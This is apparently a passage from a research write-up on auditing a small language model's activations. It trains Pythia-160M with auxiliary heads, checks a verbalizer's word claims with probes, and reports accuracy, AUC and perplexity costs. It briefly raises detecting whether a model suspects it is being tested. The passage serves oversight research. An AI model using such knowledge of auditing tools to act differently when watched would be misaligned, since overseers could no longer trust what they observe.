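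Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M with heads that had to detect whether each of 64 common words appeared in the last 64 tokens. A new NLA described the activations, and a program checked the words it named against the text. The NLA named 252 words, of which 44% (about 112) were correct. The NLA for a control model trained without the heads named 406, of which 6% (about 25) were correct.

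More than half of the verbalizer's words were still false, even though the activations contained the information. A newly trained probe, set to find the same share of the words that were present, was right about 80% of the time. Rewarding the verbalizer directly for true statements didn't close this gap, so an auditor could use the probe to check the verbalizer. In Dingeto's tests, probes ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965 on the altered model and 0.823 on the control.

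Dingeto never used the heads to measure success, for the same reason that a judge used to provide the reward shouldn't also be used to evaluate the results of training. In one run with 512 words, the heads reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, which was nearly always correct. Only the new probes showed that the words had not become easier to read. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed the problem.

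The alterations can make the model worse at predicting the next word. With 64 words, its error rose by 0.010 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the error rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or about 15% to 22% in perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps when Dingeto fine-tuned the model without the heads, but applying the heads at every tenth step preserved much of it.

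RECAP avoids the conflict between the text and the activation by making the activation hold more of the text. The auditor therefore studies a modified model, and the results are only weak evidence about a model trained without the heads. The developer must also choose the content in advance, and probes for words outside the chosen set worked no better than on the control model.

Content that can be read from activations may not affect the model's behaviour. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen content, the model's output barely changed. The heads also need correct answers to learn from. These are easy to compute for words in a text, but don't exist for questions such as whether the model suspects it is being tested.
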